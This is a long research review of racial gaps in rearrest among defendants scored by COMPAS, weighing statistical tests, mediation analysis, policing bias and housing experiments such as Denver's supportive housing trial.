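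The width of the published interval implies roughly 830 arrests in the low band over the whole follow-up, which lasted more than three years for the people assessed first. If the ratio was 1.25 from the first day, a standard test would be likely to detect it only after between a third and three-quarters of those arrests. The permutation test is stricter, so it would detect the difference later still. Detection at day 270 is therefore consistent with a constant ratio, without any accumulation. The earlier date in the first version, about seven months, is also consistent with this, because that version used a less strict method, running ordinary log-rank tests over time and applying the 5% level to each.

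The authors now describe the nine months more carefully, as the time it takes to make the disparity "statistically demonstrable". A single hazard ratio for the entire follow-up also fits poorly with a gap that opens late, because it treats the difference as constant. To show that the gap really opens late, a researcher would have to estimate the ratio separately for, say, the first six months and the next twelve, and show that the two differ. The small number of early arrests would make that comparison imprecise.

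### No significant gap is not the same as no gap

The p-values do not establish the first version's claim that, in the medium and high bands, the scores "effectively capture" rearrest patterns in both racial groups. In the medium band, the raw rearrest rates were about 32% for White defendants and 36% for Black defendants. ProPublica's model gives hazard ratios of about 1.11 for the medium band and 1.09 for the high band, so the estimates point in the same direction as in the low band.

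This study was too small to reliably detect differences of this size. By the same calculation as before, an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.11 requires about 2,800 arrests. In ProPublica's two-year file, 1,914 of 7,214 people had medium scores. The same share of this study's 8,690 people is about 2,300, so there would have been too few arrests even if everyone with a medium score had been arrested.

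If the racial gap is statistically significant in one risk band but not in another, it doesn't follow that the gap differs between them. Establishing a difference requires testing it directly. In 2016 ProPublica tested whether the gap was smaller in the medium and high bands than in the low band, and got p-values of 0.058 and 0.057. ProPublica read these as a sign that the score performs differently by race. Flores and colleagues replied that in a sample of more than 10,000 people even trivial differences can reach significance, so a result that just misses the usual threshold should not count as a finding. Their objection is fair, and it also weakens the case that the problem mainly affects low-risk defendants. The Broward records are consistent with a gap in all three bands that is largest in the low band, and nearly consistent with a gap of the same relative size in every band.

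The test also cannot detect the effects of context where context does not differ by race. If homelessness doubled the risk of arrest for everyone in the high band, and Black and White defendants there were equally likely to be homeless, the curves would coincide and the test would not reject the null hypothesis, even though context had a large effect.

### The same county, four years earlier

In an independent comparison, Florida State University researchers followed 5,575 people whom Broward County had scored in 2009 and released before trial (*Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, 2010). In the low-risk band, White defendants were rearrested slightly more often than Black defendants at every point the researchers measured.

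| Months after release | White, low band, new arrest | Black, low band, new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| 9 | 16.3% | 14.6% |
| 12 | 18.8% | 18.2% |

At twelve months, rearrest rates in the medium band were also nearly equal, at 38.7% for White defendants and 38.9% for Black defendants. The only noticeable difference was in the high band, where the rates were 58.5% for White defendants and 62.7% for Black defendants. The Florida State researchers saw no demonstrable pattern by race.

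If the hazard ratio of 1.25 had applied to these people, about 23% of Black defendants in the low band would have had a new arrest within a year. The actual figure was 18.2%. The twelve-month figures for the low band cover 1,523 people. If about half were Black and half White, the margin of error on the racial difference is about four points either way, so the shortfall is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The gap that Han and colleagues found may be specific to people scored in 2013 and 2014, or it may open mainly in the second year, which the earlier study did not reach. Two cohorts from a single county are not enough to tell which. Han and colleagues say that applying their method elsewhere would show how general the finding is.

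### What could be behind the gap

Even if the gap is real and lasting, the test does not identify its cause. The test can reject the null hypothesis if the band leaves out, or weighs badly, any factor that affects rearrest and differs by race.

Age is the most obvious possible reason why people with the same score might face different chances of rearrest. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) shows that in the Broward data the chance of a new charge within two years falls with age, and that Black defendants were younger on average when the county scored them. COMPAS uses age, but its formula is secret. If it gives too little weight to youth, Black defendants, as the younger group, will have more arrests than their scores predict, even if housing plays no part.

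Flores and colleagues' figures suggest that this could account for much of the gap. In their low band, the odds of a new arrest were about 1.33 times as high for Black as for White defendants. Their model that holds age, sex and the exact score constant implies odds only about 1.1 times as high in that band, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is imperfect because their data contain ProPublica's error and their model forces the racial difference to change smoothly from score to score. But Han and colleagues' three checks do not hold age constant, so they do not rule out this explanation.

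Policing is another possible explanation. Barenstein points out that the amount and aggressiveness of policing may affect rearrest rates. Heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods would cause label bias, a systematic difference between recorded arrests and actual offending. That would produce the pattern that Han and colleagues found, including its slow emergence, because the longer people spend on heavily patrolled streets, the more chances there are for them to be arrested.

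Courts could also contribute, because the band only roughly reflects what a judge decides. Two defendants with a score of 3 may get different bail terms, and one may spend weeks in jail while the other goes home the same day. Barenstein cites research by Cowgill on the same data, which found that longer pretrial detention itself affects later outcomes, including rearrest. If judges detained low-band Black defendants for longer, the justice system would be causing their additional arrests.

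Housing, work, food and support services remain a reasonable explanation alongside these. Han and colleagues support it with research on neighbourhood effects among low-risk people and an experiment that encouraged visits to a reentry support service. They acknowledge that their own data don't record anyone's housing, job or income, although the COMPAS questionnaire asks about all three. They have also become less confident in the explanation. The first version of their paper called socioeconomic disadvantage "one highly plausible source" of the gap and said that effective interventions must go beyond refining algorithms. The revision calls such factors "one possible explanation" and says that interventions may need to go further than that.

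When Black and White defendants with the same risk score have different rearrest rates, the gap is partly a result of how the score is built. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) includes a model, fitted to about 11,000 of the Broward defendants, that predicts rearrest from race and the raw COMPAS score, letting the score count differently for each race. Its probabilities were well calibrated. The model gives a low-scoring Black defendant a somewhat higher probability of rearrest than a White defendant with the same COMPAS score. This removes the gap among people with the same predicted risk without changing anyone's circumstances, but it increases the difference in predicted risk between the races. The survival curves show that COMPAS bands omit something that matters, but not that a better algorithm would omit it too.

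The Broward file lacks the information needed to separate these explanations. Han and colleagues propose linking rearrest records to data on housing, employment and support services, which would allow a direct test of whether the gap shrinks among people in similar circumstances. Such a study would also need to record age, time spent in jail before trial and how heavily police patrolled each person's neighborhood, since any of these could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of losing a job or home.

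## How much of the racial gap in rearrest do social conditions explain?

Social conditions probably explain some of the racial gap in rearrest, but studies differ on how much. ProPublica's Broward file has no data on housing or jobs, so the evidence comes mostly from people on probation or parole in other American states. Most of these studies test whether people in poor neighbourhoods or weak job markets are arrested more often. The argument depends on how much smaller the racial gap would be if these conditions were equal, which is harder to estimate.

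### Splitting a gap into parts

Researchers usually study this question with mediation analysis, which splits the total effect of a cause on an outcome into two parts. The indirect effect runs through a measured mediator, such as housing. Despite its name, the direct effect covers all other pathways, including those through mediators that nobody measured.

Take two invented groups of people leaving jail.

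| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with stable housing | 50% | 80% |
| Rearrest among those with stable housing | 18% | 16% |
| Rearrest among those with unstable housing | 38% | 36% |
| Rearrest overall | 28% | 20% |
| Rearrest overall if the group had B's housing | 22% | 20% |

The gap is 8 percentage points. To find the indirect effect, keep A's rearrest rate for each kind of housing but give A the housing of B, with 80% in stable homes. A's overall rate falls from 28% to 22%, so housing accounts for 6 of the 8 points. The other 2 points are the direct effect, because people in A have a rate 2 points higher than people in B with the same kind of housing. In symbols, with h for the kind of housing and Σ for a sum over both kinds,

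indirect effect = Σ P(rearrest | A, h) × [P(h | A) − P(h | B)]

direct effect = Σ [P(rearrest | A, h) − P(rearrest | B, h)] × P(h | B)

The arithmetic holds whatever causes the arrests, but concluding that better housing would remove 6 points requires assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both housing and rearrest. The table could look the same if addiction affected both. Suppose addiction adds 20 points to anyone's chance of a new arrest, and 70% of people in unstable housing have an addiction, compared with 20% of people in stable housing. Addiction then accounts for 10 points of the 20-point difference in rearrest between the two kinds of housing, and housing itself accounts for the other 10. Giving A the housing of B without treating anyone's addiction would close 3 points of the gap. Addiction accounts for another 3, and the direct effect is still 2.

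Measuring addiction would solve that problem, but some confounders are themselves results of racial inequality. Heavier patrols in group A's streets, for example, would leave more people there with records that put off landlords. A researcher who ignores the record will attribute some of its effect on rearrest to housing, but one who adjusts for it will remove part of the inequality under study, including the effect of any earlier homelessness that led to the record.

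Poor measurement usually lowers the estimate instead. If the files in the invented case listed the wrong kind of housing for one person in five, at random, the same calculation would attribute about 2 points of the gap to housing rather than 6.

### Neighbourhoods

Researchers know more about neighbourhoods than about individual homes, because they can match an address to census figures. The usual measure is concentrated disadvantage, an index that combines conditions such as local poverty, unemployment, reliance on public benefits and single-parent households. In a 2006 study of 4,630 people released from prison in Oregon, Kubrin and Stewart found that neighbourhood conditions predicted reoffending even after accounting for individual risk factors.

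Later results were mixed. *Recidivism in Context* (Jacobs, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2022) pooled 48 estimates and found an average log odds ratio of 0.03 (p = .15). This means the odds of reoffending were about 3% higher for each standard deviation of extra neighbourhood disadvantage, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An increase of one standard deviation takes an average neighbourhood to about the most disadvantaged sixth.

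The effect on some outcomes could be larger than this small average. In an earlier version of the analysis, Jacobs, Ashcraft and colleagues (2020) found a log odds ratio of 0.08 in studies that counted arrests or revocations of probation or parole, and −0.01 in studies that counted convictions or returns to prison. The racial mix of the samples made no detectable difference to the result.

These studies estimate how much a neighbourhood adds to the prediction of rearrest after adjusting for age, sex, race and criminal history. If growing up in a poor area leads to an arrest at 17, and the arrest leads to a longer record at 25, adjusting for the record removes the area's influence. The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to how much neighbourhoods explain of the whole racial gap. It is more relevant to the gap between Black and White defendants with equal scores, who tend to have similar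 records. In Flores and colleagues' low band, the odds of a new arrest were about 33% higher for Black defendants. If we assume that Black defendants lived in neighbourhoods one standard deviation more disadvantaged than White defendants did, the pooled 3% would explain about a tenth of that difference.

The estimate is much larger for low-risk people. In *Neighborhood Risk Factors for Recidivism*, Jacobs and Skeem (2021) followed 2,218 people who began probation in San Francisco between 2011 and 2014, half of them Black, and divided them into three equal groups by COMPAS score. To measure disorder, raters used Google Street View to look for litter, graffiti, loitering and homeless encampments near each person's address, and the researchers combined these ratings with police data on drug crime. They counted a new arrest or a revocation as failure.

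Over the whole sample, disorder was the only neighbourhood measure that predicted failure after controlling for COMPAS band, age, sex, race and the other neighbourhood measures, and its hazard ratio was a modest 1.11. In the low-risk group, the hazard ratios per standard deviation were 1.24 for disadvantage and 1.35 for disorder. The model predicts that 28% of low-risk people in very disadvantaged neighbourhoods would fail within a year, compared with 13% of those in the least disadvantaged. At higher risk levels, the neighbourhood made little difference. Jacobs and Skeem attribute this to saturation, meaning that people who already have many problems are likely to fail wherever they live, while people with few might fail only because of their neighbourhood.

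Part of the contrast comes from the use of ratios. A rise from 13% to 28% over four standard deviations gives the hazard ratio of 1.24 per standard deviation, while the same 15-point rise from 50% to 65% would give only 1.11. But the hazard ratios for disadvantage in the higher-risk groups are close to 1, so the use of ratios does not explain all of the contrast. Earlier studies found a similar pattern. Jacobs and Skeem cite an analysis of 21,484 former prisoners in which economic hardship among a county's Black families mattered more for Black people with shorter records.

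This fits the Broward result, where Han and colleagues found their racial gap in the low band. If Black people in that band lived in neighbourhoods one standard deviation more disadvantaged, the San Francisco ratio of 1.24 would account for nearly all of the 1.25 ratio in Broward. Under the same assumption, the pooled estimate would account for a tenth. These results differ so much that the question remains largely unsettled. The larger figure also calls for caution because race still predicted failure in San Francisco after the model included neighbourhood and COMPAS band. That study left out people without a usable address in the city, many of them homeless, so it covers few of the people with the worst housing.

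Neighbourhood differences in reoffending may also reflect who lives where. *Neighborhood Influences on Violent Reoffending Risk in Released Prisoners*, a study of more than 47,000 people in Sweden, found a 7% higher rate of violent reoffending for each standard deviation decrease in neighbourhood income. The researchers then compared the same person's reoffending while living in richer and poorer areas, which removes the influence of any trait that does not change. The difference disappeared (a ratio of 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.02). For violent crime in Sweden, people with a higher risk of reoffending seem to end up in poorer areas. The comparison can't detect any lasting effect of growing up in a poor area, because that effect stays with a person who moves.

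Comparison is also difficult in the United States because few White people live in neighbourhoods as disadvantaged as the poorest Black ones. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) describes how the sociologists Shaw and McKay faced this problem in Chicago in the first half of the twentieth century. They could not tell whether delinquency was more common among Black boys than among White boys in comparable neighbourhoods, because there were none. Even with equal poverty, they wrote, "it would not be possible to reproduce the effects of segregation". A statistical model will still produce an estimate for Black people in White conditions, but in such a city that estimate is an extrapolation.

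### Jobs and earnings

Michigan comes closest to having the linked records that Han and colleagues call for. Morenoff and Harding (2011), in *Neighborhoods, Recidivism, and Employment Among Returning Prisoners*, matched all 11,064 people paroled in the state in 2003 to police records and to the earnings employers reported for unemployment insurance. Only 22% had a reported job in the first calendar quarter after release, and the share never rose above 36%. More than nine in ten of those with jobs in the first quarter earned less than the poverty line.

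People who worked for longer had a much lower risk of every outcome, from arrest to a return to prison. Parolees in disadvantaged neighbourhoods found less work and earned less, but this did not explain the link between neighbourhood and reoffending. Being Black remained a robust predictor of reoffending after the models accounted for age, education, jobs and earnings before prison, criminal history, mental illness, substance abuse and the first neighbourhood after release.

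That remainder is a direct effect, as in the invented case, so it includes the effects of whatever the models left out. The models included work before prison but not after it, when employers may have treated Black and White applicants differently. The earnings records also miss cash jobs. Such errors, like the mislabelled housing, tend to make a mediator look weaker than it is.

The same job market may also affect Black and White people differently. Wang, Mears and Bales (2010), in *Race-Specific Employment Contexts and Recidivism*, studied men released from prison to Florida's 67 counties and measured employment separately by race. Black men were more likely to commit a new violent offence if they returned to a county with high Black male unemployment. They found no comparable effect of unemployment on White men, though White men did better in counties where more White men had manufacturing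 jobs. *Does a Rising Tide Lift All Boats?* (2014), a follow-up on changes in the labour market, reports that downturns raised violent reoffending among Black men, while the effects on White men were weaker and limited to property crime. *Do ecological effects on recidivism vary by gender, race, or housing type?* (2018) similarly reports that neighbourhood characteristics predicted rearrest among minority people but not among White people.

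If work and housing really affect risk differently in the two groups, no single percentage of the gap is "due to" them. In the invented case, if unstable housing added only 10 points to the risk in group B but still added 20 in group A, B's overall rate would drop to 18% and the gap would grow to 10 points. Giving A the housing of B would close 6 of those points, while giving B the housing of A would raise B's rate to 21% and close only 3. Housing therefore explains 60% or 30% of the gap, depending on the direction of the swap. The 60% figure is the relevant one for policy, since nobody proposes to make B's housing worse.

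County unemployment is a rough measure of one man's chance of finding a job, and it can vary with police budgets and drug markets. The Florida studies are observational, and they make it plausible that scarce work for Black men widens the racial gap in violent reoffending, but they don't show by how much.

Recent studies measure people's own difficulties more directly. In *A Study of the Context Upon Community Re-entry for Young Adults* (2026), people with housing difficulties had a 43% higher hazard of returning to custody, and people with employment difficulties a 27% higher hazard, after accounting for assessed risk and earlier incarcerations. Adding these conditions lowered the hazard ratio for assessed risk from 2.44 to 1.98, so the assessment's predictions partly overlap with problems of housing, work and supervision. The study does not compare races. *Race, Health, and Recidivism*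 (2024) compares them and finds that unmet healthcare needs partly explain the link between mental health and reoffending, with a more complicated pattern among Black people. However, it examines this link within each race, so it does not show how much of the gap between races these needs explain.

This research covers food less often. *Predicting Recidivism Fairly* (Sevigny, Johnson and Greathouse, 2021) added 67 measures of local conditions, including access to food shops, to the records of 18,028 parolees in Georgia. The final model kept only 12 of the 67. More coffee shops predicted more arrests, and some kinds of pollution predicted fewer, which the researchers found perplexing. To protect privacy, the data placed each parolee in one of only 25 large areas, which is too few to separate the effects of 67 measures. The result is therefore not evidence that food or housing is unimportant.

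*Neighborhood effects and consequences of criminal justice contact* proposes to study how neighbourhood conditions relate to what happens at each stage of a criminal case. This would help show how social conditions affect a person's record. The Michigan and San Francisco studies take that record as given.

### What causal analyses of COMPAS can say

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), a separate team, apply mediation methods to the Broward data in *Mind the Gap*. They divide the difference between White and non-White defendants into three parts. Two are the direct and indirect effects, as before. The third, the spurious effect, comes from factors that are associated with race but not caused by it, and they treat age and sex as such factors. Their mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge.

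The direct effect of race on actual rearrest was not statistically different from zero. So defendants of the same age and sex, with the same record and charge, had about the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race. This supports the suggestion that age accounts for much of the gap among people with equal COMPAS scores. The analysis has no variable for housing or work, so it does not show that they are unimportant. If homelessness led to an earlier arrest, its influence is included in the indirect effect, as part of prior offences. If it matters after release, its influence is included in the direct effect, where another omitted factor could cancel it out.

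The analysis found a direct effect of race on the COMPAS score, but not on rearrest. This may mean that the tool treats race unfairly. However, COMPAS also uses answers that ProPublica's file lacks, such as those on school and work. Racial differences in these answers would appear in this analysis as a direct effect, so social conditions could be responsible for part of that effect.

The split also depends on the causal diagram researchers draw beforehand. *Mind the Gap* treats age as a background factor, so the younger average age of Black defendants counts as spurious. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) uses nearly the same variables but treats age as a mediator, so the same difference counts as part of an indirect effect. Researchers can't determine from the data which treatment of age is correct.

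Both approaches also assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the record and the outcome. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) drops this assumption and calculates the range of values that the data allow. It still finds a positive spurious effect on the COMPAS scores of African-American defendants, meaning that some of the score gap comes from shared background causes. Giving a range reflects the uncertainty better, but this range is for the role of prior record and doesn't estimate the role of housing.

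### Arrests, patrols and supervision

All of these studies count arrests or other official decisions, and an arrest requires both an offence and a police officer who acts on it. The rearrest rates of 28% and 20% in the invented groups could therefore arise without any difference in behaviour. This would happen if 40% of each group committed a new offence and police arrested 70% of the offenders in A but only 50% in B.

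People with equal records can have an equal chance of rearrest even when arrest data are biased. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences where group A lives and one in ten where group B lives. A person from group A with two arrests has committed about ten offences, and a person from group B with two arrests has committed about twenty. If both go on to offend half as often, each can expect one more arrest. A causal analysis would find no direct effect of race, even though the person from group B committed twice as many offences before and after, because the same bias affects both the arrest record and the rearrest outcome.

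*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on research on stops and arrests to argue that arrest is a flawed measure of reoffending. It finds that the bias in the COMPAS data matches the racial bias in arrests, and treats this as strong but not conclusive evidence that arrests are the source. That caution is warranted because two biases of the same size can have different causes.

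The neighbourhood studies contain evidence that disadvantage affects policing and evidence that it affects behaviour. Jacobs and colleagues cite research from New York in which police stops rose steeply with the share of residents on public benefits, even after accounting for crime. They also found that disadvantage predicted arrests and revocations but not convictions, which is consistent with it mainly attracting police attention. However, in an exploratory breakdown of six studies, disadvantage was most strongly linked with drug arrests, which depend heavily on where police look, and with reconviction for violence, which depends on it much less. The 2022 version kept both links. Over-policing alone would not produce the link with violence, so disadvantage probably affects behaviour too.

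In Michigan, Morenoff and Harding found that parolees in more disadvantaged neighbourhoods had a lower risk of arrest, the opposite of what the over-policing account predicts. They suggest that the neighbourhood may affect how police behave. The association faded when they compared parolees within the same county. Parolees in more disadvantaged neighbourhoods did have a higher risk of returning to prison for a technical violation, such as breaking a condition of parole, though this link also weakened after adjustment.

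Supervision can also produce unequal records from equal behaviour. A probation officer who sees someone every week will discover more missed curfews and failed drug tests than one who visits every other month. Agencies supervise people with higher scores more closely, so a score can help cause the failure it predicts. This matters most for revocations, which made up 29% of the failures in San Francisco. Jacobs and Skeem found similar neighbourhood results there when they counted only new arrests, so supervision does not seem to explain those results. Supervision is also unlikely to explain the Broward gap, because the county scored those defendants before trial and Han and colleagues counted new arrests.

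Whether policing and social conditions are competing explanations for the gap depends on whether the outcome of interest is arrest or crime. If people without homes are arrested more because they spend more time in public, housing them would reduce their arrests without changing how often they break the law. That would be a success if the goal is fewer people in jail, but it would bias a study that uses arrests to measure whether housing reduces crime, a problem known as label bias.

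### Can race be a cause?

Many statisticians hold that a cause must be something that one could, at least in principle, change while holding other things constant. Race does not meet this condition, because nobody can assign a defendant a race in the way a court can assign a drug programme. On this view, a "direct effect of race" on rearrest is undefined. In keeping with this view, *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* does not interpret its COMPAS split as an identified causal effect of race. It places race at the start of its diagram by convention and describes how the difference between the groups is distributed over the measured variables.

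One reply is to study perceived race, which can change while the person stays the same. A researcher can send employers identical applications under names that suggest different races, and Han and colleagues' thought experiment similarly compares two otherwise identical defendants. This approach works for a single decision by an employer, landlord or police officer. It leaves out the history that gave one family a house to inherit and another family none, and the argument about social conditions is mostly about that history.

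Others treat race as shorthand for a set of things, including ancestry, appearance, schooling and where a person's parents could live. On this view, it makes sense to say that race affects rearrest, but the size of the effect depends on which things are included, and the age question above applies to each of them.

A simpler question is how large the gap would be if housing changed and race did not. In the invented case, the researcher calculates, as before, how far apart the two groups would be if A had B's housing. This doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's race, and it doesn't treat the remaining 2 points as a measure of discrimination. The researcher still has to know how much a stable home lowers the chance of rearrest for someone who would otherwise not have had one. In the example, the effect is either 20 points or 10, and only a 20-point effect would close 6 points of the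 gap. A trial that offers housing at random could show which is right.

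## Does stable housing reduce reoffending?

In Denver and in Maryland, researchers have offered housing by lottery to people with criminal records. Other researchers have used a hurricane in Louisiana and gaps in funding for a Chicago helpline as rough substitutes for a lottery. The strongest evidence comes from the Denver trial, which cut arrests by 40% among homeless people whom the police had been arresting several times a year, often for minor offences such as trespassing. There is much less evidence on the ordinary defendant or prisoner with a risk score, and these studies do not estimate how far housing would narrow the racial gap in rearrest.

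### How a home could lower the chance of arrest

In many cities, a person can get a citation for drinking a beer or falling asleep in a park, though neither is illegal at home. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, cites a California survey in which people sleeping outdoors reported an average of 21 contacts with the police in six months, ten times as many as people in shelters, and were nine times as likely to report a night in jail. Addiction or mental illness could account for part of that difference.

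A fixed address also helps a person keep up with a court case. Bailey, Crew and Reeve (2020), in *No Access to Justice*, describe how a citation for a minor offence can turn into a warrant and then an arrest when a homeless person misses the hearing. Depending on a study's rules, that arrest may count as reoffending even if the person has done nothing new except fail to appear. According to the Urban Institute (2022), Denver officers spent an estimated 3,627 hours in 2018 on warrants for about 2,200 people they had arrested repeatedly, who often had no address. They spent 2,789 hours arresting the same people for offences tied to homelessness.

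Housing may make it easier to get and keep a job. For *Barriers and facilitators to health during prison reentry to Miami, FL*, Mohammad, Bahrani and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve people, some recently released from prison and others professionals who worked with people leaving prison. One of the professionals wanted people to have somewhere to shower and dress for a job interview. A job can also make it easier to get housing, because landlords want tenants with an income.

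The remaining mechanism is the home's location. About a third of people leaving prison in Michigan first settle within half a mile of their old address, and 60% within five miles. In a talk published by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, the sociologist David Kirk recalled a study that had followed delinquent boys into old age. Some of the men who gave up crime said that getting away from their old neighbourhood and the people they knew there had mattered. If they were right, a stable home in the old neighbourhood could do less good than one in another city.

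### Moving away after Hurricane Katrina

To test this idea, Kirk needed something that made people move whatever their motives, because those who choose to move after prison may be more determined to change than those who go home, or may have a helpful relative elsewhere. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of the housing in New Orleans, and some prisoners who would otherwise have gone back had to settle in another parish (county).

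To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose 30% of the people released before the storm settle in a new parish, compared with 50% of those released after it, and the share who return to prison falls from 40% to 37%. If the storm affected returns to prison only by making people move, the whole 3-point fall comes from the 20% who moved because of it. Moving therefore lowered their chance of going back by 3 divided by 0.20, or 15 percentage points. Kirk's actual study, published in 2009, found an effect of the same size.

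The weak point is the assumption that Katrina affected returns to prison only by making people move. The storm also disrupted the police, the courts and the job market, and any of these could have changed how many people went back to prison. In a later paper, *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism*, Kirk, Barnes and colleagues (2017) accept that research of this kind cannot rule out other explanations. The people in the study resemble those whom prison and parole agencies score for risk. The outcome is harder to interpret, since people on parole can return to prison for breaking a condition as well as for a serious crime. The 15-point figure is an average for everyone, so it does not show whether Black and White former prisoners benefited equally.

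In a 2015 study, Kirk tested whether the number of former prisoners living in a neighbourhood affects reoffending. The study covered about 5,400 parolees, according to The Marshall Project's *You Can't Go Home Again* (2015). Kirk compared people released just after Hurricane Katrina with people released a year later, and found that each additional parolee per 1,000 residents raised a neighbourhood's recidivism rate by 11%, as HuffPost's *A Key To Preventing Recidivism May Be Spreading Ex-Prisoners Among Different Neighborhoods* (2015) reports. The increase is proportional, so adding 200 parolees to a community of 200,000 would raise a 20% rate to 22.2%, in an example from Pacific Standard's *Start Sending Parolees to New Neighborhoods*.

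Spreading parolees out would raise the reoffending rate in the places that receive more of them, but the total number who reoffend should still fall. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 residents, one with 30 parolees and the other with 10, and that 20% of parolees reoffend where there are two per 1,000 residents. The rate would be 22.2% in the first neighbourhood and 18% in the second, so about 8.5 people would reoffend. With 20 parolees in each, the number would be 8. The reduction is small, and many states make it harder to achieve by requiring parolees to return to the county where they were convicted or last lived.

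The Marshall Project reports that parolees displaced by the storm often ended up in even poorer neighbourhoods, so living in a richer area probably does not explain why moving helped. Separation from former associates might explain it, but so might differences in policing, if officers watch areas with many parolees more closely.

### A lottery for rent money in Maryland

Kirk and colleagues then tested the idea in the Maryland Opportunities through Vouchers Experiment, a lottery among 30 men recruited from four prisons. The men chosen to move got six months of free rent, but only if they left their home area. Men from Baltimore had to settle in Prince George's County, about 40 miles away, and men from Prince George's County had to settle in Baltimore.

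In 2015, a lottery gave six men the offer to move and nine men free rent in their home area. None of the fifteen had a new arrest within a year. Five of 23 similar men who had left prison just before recruitment began did, but that group was not chosen by lottery. In 2016, the researchers compared eight men who got the offer to move with seven who got a $100 gift card and no housing. Two of the eight (25%) had a new arrest within a year, compared with four of the seven (57%). Even if the offer had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about three times in ten.

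Only four of the eight men offered housing moved in. One of those four had a new arrest, and so did one of the four who never moved in, so the apartments cannot explain why the whole group did better than the men without an offer. The trial was also far too small. Researchers would need about 370 people in each group to detect a fall in rearrest from 45% to 35% four times out of five.

These men had served prison terms and had several earlier arrests, so most of them had the kind of record that risk tools score. The researchers agreed to leave out anyone the state's forecasting system rated as a very high risk for violence. All thirty were Black, although the rules did not require it, so the trial has no data for comparing races.

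The pilot's researchers had planned to pay for three months, but landlords worried that tenants would default once the money stopped. A lack of income often seemed to deter landlords more than a criminal record did.

### Supportive housing in Denver

Denver's trial was much larger and lasted longer. The police listed everyone arrested at least eight times in three years, including at least three times when they had no address or gave a shelter's address. From 2016, anyone on the list who had contact with an officer could enter a lottery. It offered 363 people a home and left 361 with the city's usual services.

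The offer combined a permanent rent subsidy with case managers, psychiatric care, drug treatment and help with food and transport. It followed an approach called Housing First, so nobody had to be sober or in treatment to qualify. Staff found and housed 285 of the 363. Leaving out those who died, 77% of the people they housed were still in stable housing three years later.

| Over three years | Effect per person offered housing | Change | Effect per person housed |
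|---|---|---|---|
| Police contacts | 8 fewer | −34% | not given |
| Arrests | 4 fewer | −40% | 5 fewer |
| Jail stays | almost 2 fewer | −30% | 2 fewer |
| Days in jail | 38 fewer | −27% | 48 fewer |

The Urban Institute, which ran the evaluation, reports effects per person offered housing. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department service that rates programmes, reports them per person housed. Both describe the same result, but the lottery winners include 78 people who never moved in. If the offer did nothing for those people, the average effect on the rest must be larger. Dividing 38 days per person offered housing by the share housed (0.785) gives 48 days per person housed.

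Much of the drop in arrests probably came from fewer arrests for things that housing lets people do legally. In 2018, trespassing made up 21% of the offences police recorded for people on the city's list, compared with 3% for everyone arrested in Denver. Over two years, the lottery winners had 52% fewer offences associated with homelessness than the comparison group. The planners had expected this because they thought people with homes would stop drinking, begging and trespassing in public. The 40% fall covers all arrests, so it does not show whether violence or theft also fell.

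The trial's drop in arrests is limited evidence about whether a person has any new arrest, which is the outcome risk scores predict. If 4 fewer arrests is a 40% cut, the comparison group averaged about ten over three years and the lottery winners about six. At that lower rate, someone arrested at random times would still have a 98% chance of at least one arrest within two years. Real arrests cluster, so more than 2% of people would avoid arrest in that time. Still, a programme could spare people many nights in jail but barely change the base rate in a table like ProPublica's.

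The participants also differ from most people with a risk score. They had averaged more than four arrests in the previous year, and the city had screened out anyone with an open felony case from the previous two years. Their records would put most of them well above the low band, where Han and colleagues found the racial gap in Broward County. About a third of the participants were Black and nearly half were White, but the evaluators did not analyse effects by subgroup, so it is unknown whether the two groups benefited equally.

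The effect of the apartment also can't be separated from the effects of the psychiatrist and the case manager, because the winners got all three. The package cost between $12,000 and $15,500 per person a year, depending on the provider. Savings on jail, ambulances and other emergency services covered about half of that.

### Emergency rent money in Chicago

The Chicago study tests a cheaper kind of help for people who still have homes. Residents who fear losing their home can call a centre that refers them to charities and public funds for help with rent, deposits or utility bills, usually up to $1,500. The funds run out and refill unpredictably, and staff may not tell callers when to try again. Two callers in the same situation can therefore get different answers depending on when they call.

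In *Does Emergency Financial Assistance Reduce Crime?*, Palmer, Phillips and Sullivan (2018) matched 8,655 callers eligible for assistance to police arrest records and followed them for at least three years. Half had called when money was available. Roughly 8 per 1,000 of them were arrested for violent crime, compared with 17 per 1,000 of the other callers, a difference of 0.87 percentage points, or 51%. The reduction was among single people and mostly in arrests for battery. Arrests for trespassing and similar outdoor offences were also lower.

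However, arrests for property crime rose, mainly for shoplifting and among people with families. The increase came about a year after the call and was strongest for callers who had asked for a deposit on a new flat. The researchers suggest that some families took on leases they could not afford and stole to keep up with the rent. Because the two changes are in opposite directions, the effect on arrests of any kind is weak, and the researchers report only "some evidence" of a fall in the second year.

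The method has two limitations. The two groups of callers differed on 6 of 39 background characteristics, when about two would be expected by chance, though the researchers describe the differences as small. Also, some people who called when funds were available received no money, and some who called when funds were unavailable received it later. Adjusting for this would make the estimated effects about 60% larger.

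Most callers were not people a court would score. Only 5.6% were arrested within a year, compared with more than 18% of Broward County's low-risk defendants in 2009. Doleac (2018), in *Strategies to Productively Reincorporate the Formerly-Incarcerated into Communities*, reports that the aid reduced rearrest among callers with at least one prior arrest, who are more like the people courts score. The main findings divide callers by household type, not by race.

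### Programmes with little or no effect

Long-term housing vouchers have less consistent effects on crime. Several American cities have handed them out by lottery, so researchers can compare winners with losers. Palmer and colleagues note that the effect varies widely with the length of follow-up, the recipient's sex and the place. In one such experiment, which limited the vouchers to low-poverty neighbourhoods, violent crime fell and property crime rose, much as in Chicago.

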